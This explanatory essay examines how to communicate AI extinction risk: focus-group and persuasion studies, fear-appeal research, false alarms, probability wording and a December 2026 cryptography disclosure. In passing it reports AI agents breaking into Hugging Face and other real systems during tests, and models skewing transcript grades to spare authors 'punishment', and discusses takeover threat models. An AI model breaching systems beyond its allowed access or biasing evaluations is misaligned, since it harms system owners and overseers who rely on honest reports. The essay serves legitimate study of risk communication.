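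Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides some support for the third explanation. Engagious, an American research firm, played messages about AI to focus groups whose members turned a dial to show how they felt at each moment. In late July, the firm tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced this argument with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the breach. Many were horrified, and they no longer found catastrophe implausible.

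Engagious does not name the client who paid for this work, and it reports impressions rather than scores. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The breach may therefore explain only part of the improvement. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules might not need to mention extinction.

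### How much can an argument change?

The argument from expert opinion also did badly in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects. The group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, mostly out of curiosity. It asked each person how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or largely powerless, showed them one argument, and asked again. One argument, from the group's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build highly capable systems with goals of their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to these systems.

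In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments for the main round of about 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points, which chance could plausibly explain.

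AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it raised their estimates less than most others. How compelling people find a message may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, which is a reason for caution about message tests in general. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, even though campaigners use it constantly. It included experts' estimate of around a 5% chance of extinction, whereas participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. One reader of the results guessed that people had lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

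Longer texts about everyday risks have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI, followed for some by a mock news article of about 400 words. One article described AI's benefits for health, work, safety and education, while the other described risks in the same areas, such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the benefits article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article did not change it. These effects may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no such rule for those who read only the definition.

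Shorter warnings have less effect. In a 2021 experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some participants read a single sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among them and 58% among those who read no such message. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Hopeful messages can also change what people want from government. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that telling Americans about AI's benefits for the environment lowered their support for regulating AI.

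Unlike these experiments, a Harvard event in March 2026 gave people an evening with a committed advocate. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 more, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

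Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers may be easier to persuade because the arguments are new to them, or because they know fewer counterarguments.

The event is weak evidence about the public. About 180 people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the results cover only 89 of them. Even before the talk began, 93% of those 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, the speaker helped to write it, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

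The measured effect of a warning depends heavily on how the researcher asks about it. Wilson had 100 people, 20 of them his friends and relatives, read a short text about AI's dangers, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement, concluded that it is easy to change people's minds. But he had asked readers to report their own change of mind, which encourages them to say yes out of politeness. When AI Impacts asked people for a number before and after, most gave the same number both times.

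Few researchers have checked whether the effects last. The blogger Scott Alexander had his readers study essays about AI risk, and about two-thirds of the rise in their concern remained a month later, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). His readers may remember such essays better than most people because they read about these subjects for pleasure.

### A forecast meets the autumn of 2026

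In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that attempts to build a popular movement around catastrophic risk would probably be "difficult, or even counterproductive". Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's posts about extinction reached a huge audience. That is consistent with the forecast, which was about whether people would act and allowed for a bold message to catch their attention before most of them dismissed it.

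There was a lot of action that autumn, but little of it came from the public. Company leaders endorsed a slowdown, six of them signed an accord at the White House, and campaigners who already worked on AI safety spread the warning. The clearest action by ordinary voters was to limit data centres, the kind of nearby, familiar problem that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on. So far, the forecast that a mass movement against extinction would be hard to build looks right.

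There is less evidence that the warnings were "counterproductive". Polls that repeated a question found concern about AI steady or slightly higher, when it should have fallen if the warnings had backfired. Those polls asked people what they thought of AI but not how important they considered it relative to prices or health care, so they could have missed a change in its priority. Concern may also have been rising for other reasons. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favours regulating AI, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and described their concern as "growing rapidly" as early as January.

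Coxon's warning was also a poor test of extinction messages alone, because it came seven weeks after a real breach. That breach had made an abstract danger believable to people in the Engagious focus groups. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly say that people responded to the concrete event, while campaigners could say that people needed the idea of extinction to see why the breach mattered.

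### Does fear backfire?

A fear appeal is a message, such as a picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, that warns people of a danger to persuade them to do something about it. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1960s about whether such messages work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents think fear makes people defensive and rarely persuades them.

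*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the evidence, contradicts this. It combined 248 comparisons involving 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. This means that a person who had seen the more frightening message would be closer to the recommended view than a person who had not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Some studies found that fear backfired, but the review could not identify any circumstances in which it generally did.

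Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help (an average of 0.43, compared with 0.21 without this reassurance). In one pair of comparisons about smoking, with almost 280 people in each, a frightening message had no effect on smokers' intentions when it offered little reassurance of this kind and an effect of 0.81 when it offered more.

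This is a problem for warnings about AI. Unlike a smoker, who can quit, a reader who learns that AI might kill everyone cannot stop a company from training a model. She can write to her representative, but she has little reason to think one letter will matter. Fear appeals were also about twice as effective when they asked for a single act, such as getting a vaccination, as when they asked for a lasting change of habit. By analogy, a warning about AI might get people to sign a petition more easily than it could keep them campaigning for years.

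Making a message more frightening helps only up to a point. In 21 comparisons between moderate and high levels of fear, the more frightening version worked no better or worse on average, though the results varied so much that a modest effect in either direction is possible. If the same is true of warnings about AI, a campaigner who already describes a serious disaster may gain nothing by adding that everyone will die.

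The review also bears on the idea that people reject messages about extinction because they avoid thinking about death. It covered 89 studies that used the word "death". When researchers measured the effect on the same day, it averaged 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that did not, a gap that could be due to chance. When researchers waited more than two weeks, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46, and the gap was even less certain. Mentioning death may weaken a message a little at first, but it does not usually make people do the opposite of the recommended action.

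Who would die might matter more. A small 1965 study compared threats to the listener, to his family and to the nation. The threat to his family had a large effect, the threat to the nation had none, and the threat to the listener backfired. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so the result is only suggestive, but it resembles the success of messages about children in the 2025 test.

This research should not be relied on too heavily. Most of it concerns health, where the danger is familiar and the remedy is known. Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the review, noted that the studies compared more frightening content with less frightening content, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. She advised against using fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). People also change their minds more easily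 than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening version made no difference.

### Do false alarms wear people out?

Weather forecasters have to warn people about storms that may miss them, and they worry that too many false alarms will make people stop listening, like the villagers in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied this with a game in which players decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Players who didn't salt paid a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. All players had a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, which sometimes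 told them to salt on nights that stayed above freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often these false alarms happened.

Players made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high, as the fable suggests, but also when it was very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast led players to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

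A good warning system has to give some false alarms. Suppose salting the roads costs $1,000 a night and an icy night without salt costs $6,000. Over five nights, each with a 20% chance of ice, a town that always salts will spend $5,000 and can expect four false alarms. A town that never salts can expect to lose $6,000. Salting is cheaper on average, though residents may complain about the wasted salt. If the forecast gives a probability, residents can see that a warm night does not prove the forecaster wrong.

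Other research partly supports these findings. In a similar economic game, players were more likely to protect themselves when given probabilities than when simply told to take precautions. The instructions became somewhat less effective because they sounded certain and then proved wrong. Inaccurate forecasts also reduce people's trust, which doesn't fully recover after the forecasts improve. But studies of how people respond to real tornado warnings have reached different conclusions about how much false alarms matter.

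These results are hard to apply to AI. The players learned every morning whether the road-ice warning had been right, but nobody gets such regular feedback about extinction. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also expects a 90% chance of looking like someone who raised a false alarm. Warnings with dates are closer to the weather game. If a campaigner says that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 and it doesn't, people can count that as a miss, even if the campaigner privately thought it only 40% likely.

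Warnings that come true may also restore trust. Engagious' conservative participants had been unmoved by the warnings of company heads, but the breach at Hugging Face gave them a real example of something like the predicted danger. The firm did not question them again, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through a year in which nothing else went wrong.

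## How to state a transformative risk without overclaiming

People who think AI may cause a catastrophe may lose the public's trust if they overclaim, but if they play down a danger that turns out to be real, they may leave people unprepared. Overclaiming means stating a claim more strongly, more precisely or with an earlier date than the evidence allows. Most of them state the worst case bluntly, talk about present harms, give a probability, or refuse to give one.

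### The blunt approach

The Singularity Institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. It wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy gives three reasons for ignoring advice to be more diplomatic. MIRI says that many other organisations already offer a diluted message, although many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. It also says that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Finally, it thinks governments will agree to something as drastic as a worldwide halt only if they understand that everyone will otherwise die. MIRI accepts that some people might dismiss it or stop inviting it to meetings.

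In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argued for speaking explicitly about the risk of extinction. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI bill, to be much more explicit about it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and one of the drafters thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He said it looks "fishy" to expect everyone to die and ask only for annual reports. He acknowledged that the bill's failure was consistent with both explanations.

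Nate Soares's better evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Endorsements are also weak evidence of how voters would respond, and messages about extinction came last in the 2025 test of what would make Americans act.

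Bluntness can turn into overclaiming. The book's title leaves out the conditions on its claim, which concerns a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly today's understanding of AI. Even with those conditions, the claim is that everyone will die. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book Review*, a reader who otherwise enjoyed the book found such absolute statements off-putting. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers thought experiments instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is far more sympathetic, spells out the conditions in his own *Book Review* and would add "probably", which would make the claim easier to defend without making it much less alarming.

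Another possible drawback is defeatism. A contributor to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* worries that people will decide a decades-long ban is impossible and give up, but adds that this is no excuse for misleading them about one's views. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander observes that MIRI and its more moderate allies both say what they believe, and that each side thinks its own message is more persuasive. At least one side must be wrong about that, unless the two messages work on different audiences.

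### Starting with harms that people can see

Present harms are easier to check. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), Amanda Shendruk points to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. In one, swindlers used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Shendruk warns that the data are very imprecise, because people submit the cases by hand and most were already public. A rising count could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more people are reporting incidents.

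Security experts took a similar approach after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Peter Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He declined to predict the future and agreed that making AI pursue the right goals looks much harder than his own work. But if the immediate risk is agents accessing systems they shouldn't, better security may be a more achievable first step.

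This strategy risks saying too little. Fraud justifies action against fraud, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want to stop the development of superintelligence. A speaker who fears extinction but mentions only fraud also hides the real reason for their proposal. Soares describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start in as little as three years.

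### Giving a probability

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended putting numbers on risks in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). People disagree about what words such as "unlikely" mean, as the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer found when he asked 23 NATO officers to put numbers on such words. Numbers also let people follow how a risk changes. In December 2021 Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

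Hickman also uses an example to show how evidence should change minds. She imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, while the second gives it 80%. If the attack happened, the second person's estimate would hardly move, but the first person's would rise to one in a thousand.

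The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. But the mistake also shows an advantage of using numbers, because nobody could have found it if both people had only said "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The main drawback is that the public may take a guess for a measurement. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of a client's savings being wiped out at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. Most probabilities that people meet, such as rain forecasts or the odds of surviving an operation, come from a known method, so they assume that an AI researcher's number does too. Valentine suggests four other ways to speak:

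| Wording | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Explain that no good model exists, then give the number as a personal estimate | The explanation gets lost when someone quotes the number |
| Say "a small but serious chance" | Nobody learns the estimate |
| Quote the median answer from a survey of researchers | It isn't the speaker's own view |
| Decline to give a number but call the risk far too high | It conveys very little |

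A number can also make later calculations look more solid than they are. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), who advises a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If he means 0.1% of a 10% risk, the figure is about 800,000. Neither calculation shows that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction.

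Forecasting smaller disasters can make probabilities easier to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing losses that range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. But titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that a trend in deaths from AI would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear. Accurate forecasts of small disasters would therefore provide only limited support for a forecast of extinction.

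### Refusing to give a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against these estimates in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- **From past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction from AI.
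- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.
- **From personal judgement.** Here the listener has to trust the forecaster, and forecasters disagree enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

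A good forecasting record on other questions can't settle whom to trust. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for something with a one-in-a-million chance. This error barely affects that forecaster's overall score, because few of the forecasts concern such rare events and each one changes the score very little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to identify the better forecaster by one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion by another.

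Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of risk estimates that nobody can justify to the public. They also doubt that officials understand these estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's figure should be.

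The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) argued that people who oppose basing policy on these estimates misunderstand Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about an event that has never happened. That misses their argument, because they accept such probabilities in principle but object that P(doom) estimates have too little evidence behind them.

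A reader's comment on the essay is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and the reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Hickman similarly pointed out that their word "negligible" is itself an estimate. A government that turns down a precaution has judged the risk too small to justify it, even if nobody states a number.

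Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in 2026, recommends policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. This works for cheap measures, such as better security for hospitals. It doesn't help with an expensive measure that is worthwhile if the risk is 10% and foolish if it is 0.01%, and a halt to AI development may be one. The republished version explains that the essay was meant to make policymakers recognise that no tested method had produced these probabilities, not to stop safety advocates from using them.

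### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, assigns numerical ranges to its probability words. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood these words. Readers gave them meanings closer to 50% than the panel intended, so their estimates were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Their interpretations were closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

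Speakers may avoid such ranges for fear of looking ignorant. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether that fear is justified, using four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website. People read short news texts on subjects such as immigration and climate change. Some texts expressed uncertainty, either in words or as a range of numbers. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the texts used words. In a follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) included a survey experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source.

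Honesty can still make a message less persuasive. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared one-sided messages with balanced ones that admitted risks and uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more, but those who read the one-sided message ended up more in favour of nuclear power. A campaigner may therefore have to choose between gaining readers' trust and winning their support.

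All these experiments concerned subjects backed by measurements or research. When a statistician gives a range for unemployment, everyone agrees that unemployment exists and that surveys can measure it. But a range of 1 to 20% for the chance of extinction reflects disagreement about whether the danger is real, and readers may be less forgiving of that.

### When a machine "thinks" or "wants"

Ordinary words can inflate a claim even when its numbers are sound. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words that have both an everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. They call it "glosslighting" when speakers benefit from the richer everyday meaning and can retreat to the technical one if someone objects.

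One of their examples is "reasoning". Researchers found that language models solved more problems when they first wrote out intermediate steps. The researchers left open whether the models were "actually 'reasoning'", but wrote in their paper's title that the technique "elicits reasoning". The word "alignment" is ambiguous too. To the public it suggests that an AI shares human values, but in practice it often means that the AI scores well on a narrow measure, such as how highly people rate its answers.

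LaCroix and colleagues object to confusion that is foreseeable and that institutions reward, whether or not the speaker intends to mislead. This makes the charge easy to bring, since most technical terms borrowed from everyday speech will confuse someone. The charge also doesn't show that the abilities are unreal, because a model that writes out its steps does solve more problems, whatever the process is called.

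The word "wants" matters more in claims about extinction, because the argument for extinction assumes that a capable AI will pursue goals of its own. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* never establishes this. When the reviewer republished the piece, he added new evidence against his own criticism. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts, and they gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would.

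A careful report would give the instructions and the two percentages, so readers could judge whether it is fair to write in a headline that AI "wants" to protect others from punishment. These details also make the report more useful than the headline alone, because other researchers can repeat the test with different instructions.

Avoiding human terms altogether can make an incident sound too harmless. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to Hall, the company first described these mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The term "operational failure" leaves out what the models did with their internet access, though "recklessness" suggests a human character.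 The fullest description covers both the setup mistake and the models' actions.

### How two warnings became one

The two most quoted warnings of September 2026 show how small differences in wording can change a claim about risk. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger put his own estimate at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036.

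International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that both men also said current models do not threaten human survival. Those who quoted the two men rarely included this caveat.

Many readers saw the two mixed together. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cited a "whistleblower" for a more than 10% chance of extinction by the next football World Cup. In an article criticising careless numbers, Shendruk quoted Hubinger accurately but gave his deadline as 2030 a few lines later. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* kept the ten years but attributed the 10% to Coxon. The Wall Street Journal report in Mint, *How would AI actually kill us all?*, kept the two separate.

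The mistake would more than double the risk if a 10% chance over ten years were spread evenly, because only about 4.3 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but he gave no figure for 2030, and nobody can work one out from what he wrote.

### One sweeping sentence, rewritten

Suppose a researcher at an AI company posts, "AI is the most consequential technology in history, and it could kill us all within a few years." The sentence combines claims about scale, speed and danger, so the first step is to separate them. "Most consequential in history" also needs a measure and a comparison, such as the industrial revolution's effect on how much people produce.

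The next step is to add conditions. The researcher presumably doesn't expect disaster if governments halt the work next year, so the claim should include an assumption about what governments will do. The third step is to add dates, preferably as a range, because readers tend to take a single year for the whole forecast, as many did with the title of *AI 2027*.

Stating the probability of each step separately shows where people disagree. A researcher might see a 50% chance that somebody will build a superintelligence by the end of 2036, and a 20% chance that such a system, if built, would kill everyone. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance that both happen. A sceptic who accepts the first figure but puts the second at 1% would arrive at 0.5%. The two could then argue about whether a superintelligence could be controlled rather than when it will be built.

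Finally, the researcher should name the evidence, disclose any financial interest and say what would change the estimate. With invented figures, the result might be:

> I expect AI to raise what people can produce by at least as much as the industrial revolution did, though I can't say how quickly. If companies carry on as they are and governments don't stop them, I think there is an 80% chance that the first superintelligence will arrive between 2028 and 2045, and a 50% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2036. If it does arrive by the end of 2036, I put the chance that it will kill everyone at 20%. These numbers are my judgements, not calculations. AI is already speeding up AI research, and agents have attacked outside computers without being told to, but nobody has tested a superintelligence. I own shares in my employer, which may gain if you believe my first sentence. If independent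 testers could reliably find harmful goals that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, I would halve the 20%. If they kept failing as models improved, I would raise it.

Few newspapers would print all of that, and Valentine is right that explanations get lost in quotation. The researcher can partly prevent this by putting the essential caveats in one short sentence: "My guess is a 10% chance that somebody builds an AI by 2036 that goes on to kill everyone." Anyone who quotes the number will probably also quote "guess" and the date.

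### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. The companies had to describe the danger without giving attackers instructions.

The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. They also promised to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Because the move will take effort and money, the promise is better evidence that they take the problem seriously than strong wording would be.

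They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. As Libnanews' *Encryption* points out, readers therefore can't tell which services are at risk. "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet" could describe a little-used algorithm or one that almost every website depends on.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the two algorithms attacked, HAWK and a weakened version of AES, described both attacks and said that neither affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to check, because anyone could run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret keys. Outsiders can't check the December findings this way, but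 the reason for secrecy is much stronger when an algorithm is in use.

Government agencies have provided some outside confirmation. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. This is compatible with "no immediate threat", because replacing cryptography takes years, so a danger that is years away can still be urgent. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but also saw no immediate threat. Confirmation from two governments is much better than the companies' word alone, although the public still has to take it on trust.

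Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that the companies' findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The fall shows that investors were worried, but they knew no more about the methods than anyone else. The report about RSA-2048 also doesn't establish whether Bitcoin is secure, because Bitcoin uses a different kind of cryptography to authorise payments.

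The companies also stand to gain from the announcement, because it advertises what their unreleased models can do. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She may well be right, but the argument also serves the interests of companies that many people want to slow down.

Overall, the companies claimed less than they might have. They could have made the announcement easier to check later by publishing a hash of their full findings, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal a document's contents but changes if anyone alters them. Once the companies released the details, anyone could confirm that they matched the December findings.

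### What a reporter should ask

A reporter who hears a warning about AI could ask the speaker:

- Is this your own estimate or someone else's, and did you calculate it or judge it?
- What exactly would happen, and by the end of which year?
- Does the estimate assume that companies and governments will respond to the danger? A large asteroid heading for Earth would be far less dangerous if people were going to deflect it, and an estimate for AI depends on the same kind of assumption.
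- What did the AI do, what had people told it to do, and how often did it happen?
- Who outside the company has checked this, and what did the company let them see?
- What do you gain if people believe you, and what have you given up because you believe it yourself?
- What do you expect to happen in the next year that a sceptic doesn't?

Most of these questions apply equally to people who call the danger negligible. Someone who refuses to give a probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can still say what event would persuade them that governments should restrict AI development.
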